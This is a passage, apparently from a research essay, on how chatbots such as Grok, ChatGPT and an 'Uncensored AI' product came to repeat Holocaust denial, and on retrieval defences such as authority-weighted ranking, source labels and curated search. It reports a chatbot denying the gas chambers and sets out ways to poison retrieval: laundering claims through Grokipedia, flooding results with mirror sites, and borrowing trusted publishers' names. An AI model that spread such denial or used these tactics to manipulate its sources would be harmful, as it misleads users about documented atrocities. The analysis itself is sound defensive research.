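| 2 | A user on X repeats the claim and asks Grok about it; Grok agrees | No |
| 3 | Grokipedia's article on the camp cites the conversation with Grok | No |
| 4 | ChatGPT retrieves the article and repeats the claim, citing Grokipedia | No |

The filter checks only the page that ChatGPT retrieves in step 4, not the denier's website. A user who opens the citation finds a page that looks like an encyclopedia and would have to follow two more links to find where the claim began. If the person on X didn't link to the denial site, the user can't reach it by following links.

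Grokipedia's citations make step 3 more plausible. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that 1,050 of them were to conversations with Grok that users had shared. In one, a user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt, and a claim from Grok's reply appeared near the top of Verhofstadt's article. Nobody has reported a denial claim reaching Grokipedia this way, but it could have cited an answer like the one about Auschwitz.

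OpenAI told The Guardian that ChatGPT's search draws on a broad range of public sources and applies safety filters to reduce the risk of showing links associated with "high-severity" harms, and that its citations show which sources informed an answer. It also said it had continuing programmes to filter out low-credibility information and influence campaigns. xAI replied only, "Legacy media lies."

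OpenAI's answer is reasonable but incomplete. Its safety filter might well block a denial site, but an encyclopedia article about a British historian would be unlikely to trigger it. ChatGPT also cites only the page it used, not the sources behind that page.

One improvement would be to check the sources that each cited page relies on. GPT-5 averaged 20 citations per answer in Vykopal and colleagues' audit, and a Grokipedia article has about 50. If all 20 pages had that many, a program would need to look up about 1,000 domains, which takes very little time. However, it would produce many false alarms, since it would flag the article on *American History X* as readily as the one on Don Black. It would also miss uncited claims in Grokipedia.

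Checking the claim itself is more promising, because a model could look for deniers' common arguments in any page it retrieves, whatever the domain. This could catch the delousing story, if only because deniers tell it about so many places. It would not catch the errors about Evans, which are not on any list of denial claims.

### A chatbot that advertises its lack of filters

In all these cases the companies treated the result as a mistake, or at least said they tried to avoid it. The makers of Uncensored AI, by contrast, present it as an alternative to ChatGPT that gives "unfiltered information" on controversial subjects, according to Mediafax's *Ce este Uncensored AI, chatbotul acuzat că promovează teorii ale conspirației*.

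Euronews journalists testing the chatbot for *Uncensored AI* (2026) asked it whether the Holocaust was a real historical event. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Euronews*, the chatbot called the Holocaust a lie, denied that anyone had found gas chambers at Auschwitz, and claimed that Hitler wanted only to deport the Jews to Madagascar. The ruins of the gas chambers are still at Birkenau. German officials did plan a deportation to Madagascar in 1940 but dropped the idea, and by the end of 1941 German forces and their helpers had shot hundreds of thousands of Jews in the occupied Soviet Union.

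According to DCNews' *Chatbotul care răspândește teorii ale conspirației despre Europa*, the chatbot sometimes gave a more balanced answer when the journalists repeated a question. This suggests that the model can produce the ordinary account, but that something, perhaps its instructions or further training, pushes it towards conspiracy theories. The product's advertising makes it more likely that this push is deliberate than accidental, though it doesn't prove that anybody told the model to deny the Holocaust.

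Better sources would probably do little to improve such a product, because a model can write denial without retrieving any. The answers can also spread well beyond the chatbot's users. Three American influencers with a combined 3.4 million followers on X posted screenshots of the chatbot's other conspiracy claims as if they were independent confirmation.

### From an incident to a rate

These cases show that chatbots have given denial answers to the public, but nobody outside the companies knows how many similar questions the chatbots answered well. Two known denial answers by Grok in a year would be one in 500 if users had asked it 1,000 questions about the Holocaust, but one in 500,000 if they had asked a million. The true rate could be higher, since most bad answers probably go unnoticed.

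People are also more likely to notice some failures than others. The French post was about Auschwitz, the best-known camp, and Holocaust denial is a crime in France. The Auschwitz Memorial saw the post and objected. A false answer in Khmer about a Cambodian prison would have gone unreported until someone recognised the error, and if it came in a private chat, it might never have become public. Incident reports will therefore make Grok look worse than its rivals, and make chatbot answers about the Holocaust look less accurate than answers about other atrocities, whether or not either is true.

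Incidents also rarely show whether an error came from training or web search. ChatGPT's answer on Evans cited Grokipedia, which makes web search the likely source, but the model could have learned the same errors in training. Grok's answer about Auschwitz has no such clue. Determining its source would require the full text that the model received on 17 November, including the thread, any posts it retrieved and the instructions in force. xAI would have those records, if it kept them, and the Paris judges are better placed than any researcher to request them.

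## Ranking memorial institutions and rebuttal archives above denial sites

When a search returns both a museum's page and a denier's, the company that runs the chatbot can influence which of them shapes the answer. It has five main options:

- block known denial domains
- move trusted sites up the results
- search only a curated collection, such as the websites of museums and archives
- tell the model how reliable each source is
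- decline to answer when the search finds no reliable page

Blocking denial sites is the simplest option, and there is little excuse for not doing it, but it misses copied pages and claims that arrive indirectly through a site like Grokipedia. It also hinders people who study deniers. The hard part of the other four options is judging which sources are reliable.

### How much weight to give authority

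A simple way to move trusted sites up is to score each page like this:

score = relevance + w × authority

The weight w determines how much authority counts. Suppose a denier's page about a camp has a relevance of 0.9, because it closely matches the question, and an authority of 0.1. A museum's page has a relevance of 0.7 and an authority of 0.9. The museum's page ranks higher when 0.7 + 0.9w is greater than 0.9 + 0.1w, or when w is above 0.25.

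| Weight | Denial page | Museum page |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.60 |

The weight has to be much higher if the accurate page belongs to a small, unrated memorial society. With a default authority of 0.35, the society's page ranks above the denier's only if the weight is above 0.8.

Too much weight on authority can also rank a barely relevant page above a useful one. A museum's page of opening hours might have a relevance of 0.2 and an authority of 0.9, while a local historian's excellent blog post has 0.9 and 0.5. Once the weight passes 1.75, the opening hours rank above the blog post.

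Adding the two numbers this way has a mathematical justification. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (Bayiz, Amini and Topcu, 2026) studies how to reorder posts on X. If each post has its own value to readers, and they are less likely to see it than the post above it, then sorting by value plus weighted credibility gives the best available trade-off between the two. Any order with more credibility near the top has less value there.

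A chatbot company that buys its results from a search engine may see their order but not their scores. Bayiz and colleagues also have a method for this case, which raises credibility while moving posts as little as possible. It came within 7% of the best trade-off.

Giving a museum's page extra weight in the ranking helps only if the search retrieves that page. Systems of this kind first collect a pool of relevant pages and then reorder it. If the pool holds 15 pages and the museum's is the 16th most relevant, the extra weight has no effect. The company could collect a larger pool or run a second search limited to trusted sites, but neither will help if no museum has written a page on the subject.

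### What happened when researchers changed the ranking

The experiments on ranking covered invented events, health and general fact-checks. None used denial texts, so their results apply to denial only by analogy.

The top search result can strongly affect a model's answer when the model cannot rely on memory. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four imitation internets with 15,476 articles about invented subjects, so that models could not answer from memory. They then put one false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although it had unlimited access to truthful articles. It barely searched more than usual, making 6.6 searches and page visits per question instead of 6.5. The accuracy of people using the same search tool fell from 98% to 93%.

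An invented event is a fair stand-in for a camp that a model has no information about, but not for Auschwitz. The models are also old by now. More importantly, Shah and Ozgur tested only the top position, so their experiment can't show how much it would help to move a false page down to fifth.

In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) tested ranking by source type on 120 health documents, ten of which they had written to be false or misleading. They multiplied each document's relevance by a score for its type of source, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed research to 0.30 for AI-generated text. The share of top-five results relevant to the question rose from 48% to 72%. But across ten searches, the total number of false or misleading documents in the top five fell only from 16 to 14, and in two of the searches the number rose.

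That is a weak result, because every false document carried the label of an unreliable type of source. When the researchers forged the labels, false documents were even harder to keep out. The improvement was probably small partly because the system reordered only the 15 most relevant documents. If a pool contains few good pages on a subject, bad ones will fill the remaining places however low they score.

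### What there is to rank

For the Holocaust, there is a great deal of reliable material:

- The US Holocaust Memorial Museum publishes the *Holocaust Encyclopedia*, with short articles in many languages. Its multi-volume *Encyclopedia of Camps and Ghettos* is probably the best single source on obscure camps.
- Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, has a database of victims' names and another on murder sites in the occupied Soviet Union.
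- The Auschwitz Memorial publishes research and teaching material about the camp and corrects false claims in public, as it did with Grok.
- The Arolsen Archives in Germany have put millions of documents about individual victims online.

Original documents can also correct mistakes that don't come from denial sites. Conspiracy Watch's *Preserving the Historical Truth of the Holocaust in the Artificial Intelligence Era* describes an answer in which ChatGPT claimed that the Wannsee Protocol, the record of a 1942 meeting of Nazi officials, referred to gas chambers. It doesn't, though it clearly shows the officials' genocidal intent. Deniers can exploit this kind of error, and a model given the protocol would be less likely to make it.

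Rebuttal archives answer deniers point by point, which museums rarely do. After the Irving case, Deborah Lipstadt's university, Emory, created Holocaust Denial on Trial, a site with the trial transcripts, the expert reports, the judgment and short answers to common denial claims. Ken McVay, a Canadian, started Nizkor in the 1990s to answer deniers on early internet forums. It includes a reply to each of the Institute for Historical Review's 66 questions and answers about the Holocaust.

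Because these pages repeat the deniers' wording, they match a denier's question better than a museum's general history does. In the Semlin example, a rebuttal headed "Was the van for delousing?" would match the question as closely as the denier's own page. An automatic rating system might rate the rebuttal too low, though. Nizkor began as a volunteer project, and a system that sorts sources by type could easily class it with blogs.

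Nobody seems to have published a check of which of these sites AI crawlers can read. Rebuttal archives are more fragile than museums, since many depend on a few people. The Holocaust History Project, whose members helped locate the openings in the roof of a Birkenau gas chamber, lost its website in the 2010s. A French group that rebuts denial saved a copy, but a search system that assigns authority to the original domain would not extend it to the copy.

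Other atrocities have museums, archives and, in most cases, court records.

| Atrocity | Museums and archives | Court records |
|---|---|---|
| Armenian genocide | Armenian Genocide Museum-Institute, Yerevan | Ottoman courts-martial of 1919–20 |
| Holodomor | Holodomor Museum, Kyiv; Holodomor Research and Education Consortium, University of Alberta | No international trial |
| Nanjing | Memorial Hall of the Victims, Nanjing | Tokyo war crimes tribunal |
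| Cambodia | Documentation Center of Cambodia; Tuol Sleng Genocide Museum | UN-backed tribunal in Phnom Penh |
| Rwanda | Genocide Archive of Rwanda | UN tribunal for Rwanda |
| Srebrenica | Srebrenica Memorial Center | UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia |

The Srebrenica Memorial Center publishes regular reports on denial, but these cases probably have nothing on the scale of the Holocaust rebuttal archives. Memorials are also not always authoritative. The Nanjing memorial, which the Chinese state runs, gives a death toll of 300,000, at the top of the range of historians' estimates. A chatbot that cites this figure should say whose it is.

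### Do models notice who published a page?

A museum's name might influence a model's answer even if nobody changes the ranking, but evidence from 2024 suggested that answers depended mostly on other things. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models pairs of real web passages that disagreed on questions such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and recorded which passage each answer followed. Adding scientific references or a more neutral tone generally made no difference or made a passage less persuasive, while adding an opening line saying that the text was about the user's question made it considerably more persuasive.

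With those models, a denier gained little by adding footnotes but a lot by writing an encyclopedia entry on the exact question asked. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now very old. Wan and colleagues did not show the models who had published each passage.

Newer studies do show models the publisher's name, and it strongly affects what they choose. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models articles with the same content under different publishers' names. Several models had strong preferences, and telling them to ignore the source mostly didn't work. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, studied AI agents that search for things such as products and hotels on a user's behalf. When an item from a source the agents favoured met one fewer of the user's requirements than an item from a source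 they didn't favour, they still picked the worse item about two-thirds of the time.

Models' source preferences should help famous museums, but they could also help impostors. Song and colleagues found that agents chose an item more often when it was relabelled with a favoured source. Khan and colleagues found that models recognise a publisher partly by how its name looks, and warn that attackers could exploit this. Deniers have long used academic-sounding names, such as "Institute for Historical Review", but nobody seems to have tested how models rate that one.

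Models can favour a repeated claim over one from a more reputable source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models contradictory facts about fictional people, places and organisations, each with an invented source. Most of the models favoured claims from government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. But if the prompt contained a social media user's claim twice, all 13 preferred it to the government's. Telling the models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough.

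A denier who runs several mirror sites could benefit from this without trying. The company can remove exact copies before they reach the model, but reworded copies are harder to remove. Training may work better. Schuster and colleagues trained one small model to answer the same way with and without the repetition. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training reduced the effect by up to 79%.

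### Labels and warnings

Telling a model how reliable a source is works on only some models. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) asked four models multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with a line saying that a source had chosen a specific wrong answer. They varied the source's stated accuracy. The table shows how often models switched from a correct answer to the source's wrong one.

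| Model | Source "correct 20% of the time" | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Qwen followed a source that was usually wrong as readily as one that was usually right, so a reliability label would not have helped. The models ran with their optional reasoning turned off, and a chatbot that reasons before answering may well do better.

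*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in very small models. Suggesting an answer made the models more likely to give it, even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as zero. Warnings not to trust a quoted excerpt weakened its influence but did not remove it. Stating that a particular answer was wrong did work. If larger models behave the same way, a label on a denial page should correct the claim ("the SS used this van to murder prisoners") and not just warn about the publisher.

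The most direct comparison of the options is in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, by Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025). They collected 611 claims for which a Google search had returned pages on both sides, and asked three models whether each claim was true. They tried removing sources with poor ratings, adding a weighted credibility score to each passage's relevance score (the same formula as in the museum example), and giving the model a description of each source alongside its text. The descriptions and ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check.

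| Method | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| No source information | 71.4% | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Remove unreliable sources | 71.5% | 78.4% | 77.7% |
| Weighted ranking | 67.8% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Describe each source | 73.2% | 79.2% | 79.9% |

Describing the sources worked best, and weighted ranking made the results worse. All these scores are unimpressive, since a program that answered "false" every time would have scored 79.5%. The models are also from 2024 or earlier.

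Ge and colleagues suggest that ranking failed because the most credible source often lacks the relevant evidence, and because a single number leaves out most of what is known about a publisher. Missing ratings may also have contributed. When the researchers had a language model write descriptions for unrated sources, weighted ranking did almost as well as using no source information.

This counts against relying on ranking alone, but ranking is better suited to denial than to most false claims. The claims in that test came from all kinds of publishers, including reputable ones that had made a mistake. With Holocaust denial, the gap in reliability between sources is about as wide as it can be, and the reputable ones have usually written about the subject in question, except where there is a data void.

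Letting a model judge how trustworthy its documents were helped little in a preliminary test. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports that the score rose only from 85.03 to 85.19 when the model made this assessment before rewriting its answers.

### Agreement between pages

Some researchers avoid ratings by looking for agreement. Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, assume that true claims tend to recur across sources while false ones contradict one another. Their program works as follows:

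1. It splits the retrieved pages into sentences and treats each as a claim.
2. A second model judges whether claims from different pages support or contradict one another.
3. Each claim gets a score of log(1 + n) + α × trust + β × relevance, where n is the number of claims that support it, trust is a rating of the domain, and α and β are weights.
4. The program drops claims until the remaining ones are consistent.
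5. If the remaining claims still conflict too much, or come from too few domains, the chatbot ignores the search and answers from memory.

The program greatly raised GPT-4o-mini's factuality score on pages that the researchers had deliberately corrupted. With half of the pages corrupted, the score rose from 53.9 with an ordinary search to 83.4 with the program. With all of them corrupted, it rose from 39.9 to 78.0, slightly above the 75.9 the model scored without search.

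Denial sites could defeat this method because they agree with one another. Suppose four denial sites carry the same claim about a camp and one museum contradicts it. Each copy of the denial claim has three supporters, so its first term is log 4, or about 1.39, while the museum's is zero. If trust is 0.1 for the denial sites and 0.9 for the museum, and relevance is equal, α must exceed 1.73 for the museum's claim to score higher. Eletter and colleagues deliberately keep the influence of domain ratings small. Once the program dropped the museum's claim, the four remaining domains would agree perfectly, and it would probably treat them as reliable.

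The program also runs extra searches for evidence against the leading claims, which would help only if such evidence is online. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) likewise estimates a document's credibility from how well it fits with the others. Both methods suit subjects with many independent sources. For an obscure camp with only one reliable page about it, a list of known denial publishers would be more useful.

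### Who decides what is reliable

Many of the studies described so far took their authority scores from Media Bias/Fact Check or from Wikipedia, whose volunteer editors debate sources in public and record the results in a list. The list covers sources that editors have argued about repeatedly, so a museum may be missing simply because nobody has objected to it.

Automatic ratings cover more sites but can be poor for the lesser-known ones that matter here. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that a model's assessments of eight well-known news brands correlated closely with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings (0.88), though the model overrated the Daily Mail. According to *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), Llama rated one website low because it couldn't find any information about it, and misjudged others after guessing from their names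 what they were. That approach would underrate a small memorial society and might overrate a denial publisher with a respectable name.

People also disagree bitterly about who should rate sources. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta describes a campaign against Wikipedia's list. Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger argues that the list favours outlets like CNN over right-wing ones such as The Epoch Times because of partisan bias, and he wants the site to abolish what he calls its "source blacklists". Republican politicians have demanded the names of the volunteers who settle disputes between editors. DiResta defends the list because its rules are public and anyone can argue with them, whereas a complaint to Grokipedia goes to a chatbot. She has a personal stake, as Grokipedia published false claims about her work.

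She also tested the search tool on Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social. The tool cited almost nothing but a few conservative outlets, yet its answer that the 2020 election had not been stolen was correct, because Fox News had acknowledged this in the articles the tool relied on. A tool that draws on few sources can evidently give a correct answer, but only on points that those sources get right.

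These are mostly arguments about partisan news, and a company doesn't need to settle them to deal with denial. It could leave the ranking of newspapers unchanged and have historians maintain a short list of denial publishers and a longer one of archives, memorials and courts. It should publish both lists so that people can challenge them. Some cases would still be difficult.

### When the denier is a government

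Governments that deny atrocities run ministries, academies and commissions whose websites look official. Turkey's foreign ministry and the state-funded Turkish Historical Society have published material denying that the killing of the Armenians was genocide. Most genocide scholars reject that position, and diplomats' reports and court records from the time contradict it.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's scores would favour such a site. Government sources get 0.90 and reports by organisations get 0.70, and each figure is multiplied by the page's relevance. A ministry's page with a relevance of 0.9 would score 0.81, while a museum classed as an organisation could score at most 0.70, because relevance can't exceed 1. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon chose those numbers for health information, where trusting governments is usually sensible, but Schuster and colleagues' models favoured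 government sources without being instructed to.

A government can also make denial look scholarly. In 2021 a commission set up by Republika Srpska, the Serb-run part of Bosnia, published a report of more than a thousand pages that denied that genocide took place at Srebrenica. An Israeli historian of the Holocaust chaired the commission. International courts have ruled that the killings there were genocide, and DNA tests have identified nearly 7,000 of the victims. A ranking system that looked for an official publisher, qualified authors and a long bibliography would rank the report highly.

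The obvious fix is to rate sources by subject. The Turkish foreign ministry, for example, is reliable on visa rules but not on the Armenian genocide. Models can already make some such distinctions. In Khan and colleagues' tests, they chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical papers but only 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. Somebody would still have to specify which governments are unreliable on which crimes, and a company that does business in those countries may be reluctant to. Court judgments are a better basis for these ratings than the company's own opinion, but no international court tried the organisers of the Armenian genocide or the Holodomor.

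### Distortion on Wikipedia

Most rating systems would give Wikipedia a fairly high score, and for the main facts of the Holocaust it deserves one. Its coverage of the Holocaust in Poland is more contentious. In *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust* (2023), the historians Jan Grabowski and Shira Klein examined 25 articles and nearly 300 discussion and other internal pages. They concluded that a small group of dedicated editors had promoted a Polish nationalist version of events.

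According to Grabowski and Klein, the articles played down Polish antisemitism and exaggerated both how much Poles had done to save Jews and how much Jews had collaborated with the Nazis. Some Poles risked their lives to hide Jews, while others betrayed, robbed or murdered them. The articles distorted this history rather than denying the Holocaust. The most notorious error was more blatant. For about 15 years, Wikipedia carried the claim that the Germans had gassed some 200,000 people, mostly Poles, at a camp in Warsaw. The camp existed and thousands died there, but there is no good evidence that it was an extermination camp with mass gassings.

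Wikipedia's arbitration committee opened a case soon after the paper came out. The committee rules on editors' conduct, not on article content, and in May 2023 it barred some editors from the subject. Klein objected that this did not correct the distortion itself. Piotr Konieczny, a sociologist and one of the editors the paper criticised, later published a reply in *Holocaust Studies*. He disputes that there was any intentional distortion, and argues that the paper contains errors and relies too much on a banned user's version of events.

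For a search system, the accuracy of particular articles matters more than the dispute over motives, and editors have since corrected some of the errors. A single score for all of Wikipedia can't reflect these differences in accuracy. A citation audit like those described earlier couldn't either, because it would count every one of these articles as a reputable source.

Stricter sourcing rules help but still require judgement. Since 2019 the arbitration committee has expected articles on Poland's wartime history to rely on scholarly work or publications by reputable institutions. Poland's Institute of National Remembrance, a state body with important archives and many professional historians, could qualify, but critics, including Grabowski, accuse it of promoting a flattering version of Polish history. Blocking it would exclude valuable documents, and ranking it first on Polish–Jewish relations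 would take a side in the dispute.

### Rebuttals that look like denial

Demoting every page that contains denial phrases would also push rebuttal archives down the rankings, because they have to quote the claims they answer. It would penalise the museum in the Semlin example for quoting "delousing van", although that quotation had raised its score. Ge and colleagues warn that filtering sources can cause a related problem, because a model may need access to a misleading claim to identify what is wrong with it.

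Authoritative sources can also mislead the model. Many search systems give the model only the part of a document that best matches the question. Wan and colleagues' system, for instance, took the most relevant 512 tokens, or roughly 380 words. It could easily select Irving's argument about the gas chambers from Charles Gray's judgment and leave out the finding that rejects it. The model would then receive a denier's argument with the High Court listed as its source.

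A developer could reduce this risk by attaching the court's conclusion to every passage from the judgment. Rebuttal archives are easier to handle because they usually put a claim and its rebuttal on the same short page.

### When the search finds nothing reliable

Searching only a curated collection would keep out almost all denial sites, but it would also miss some useful sources. For many small camps, the best account may be in a local historian's article that the collection leaves out.

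The project best placed to test this has not yet published results. *Team led by Todd Presner receives $308,000 grant* (Brenner, 2026) describes a three-year study at the University of California, Los Angeles, which grew out of a collaboration with the US Holocaust Memorial Museum. The researchers plan to track over time how Claude, Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT answer questions about the Holocaust, and to test whether pointing models to authoritative sources makes their answers more accurate.

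If a curated search finds nothing, the chatbot can answer from memory or decline. MIRAGE answers from memory, which suits a question about Auschwitz but not one about a camp about which the model has learned little. Models are also bad at declining. When Schuster and colleagues gave 13 models two contradictory claims, no sources and the option "Can't be answered", eight gave that option a probability below 10%, although it was the only sensible choice. A rule for when to decline would therefore have to be built into the search software, not just written in the prompt.

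If a chatbot only refuses to answer, a curious user could turn to the denier's article. When asked about an obscure camp where the SS used a gas van, the chatbot could instead explain what historians know about gas vans in general, say that it found no reliable page on their use at that camp, and name an archive that might hold the records.
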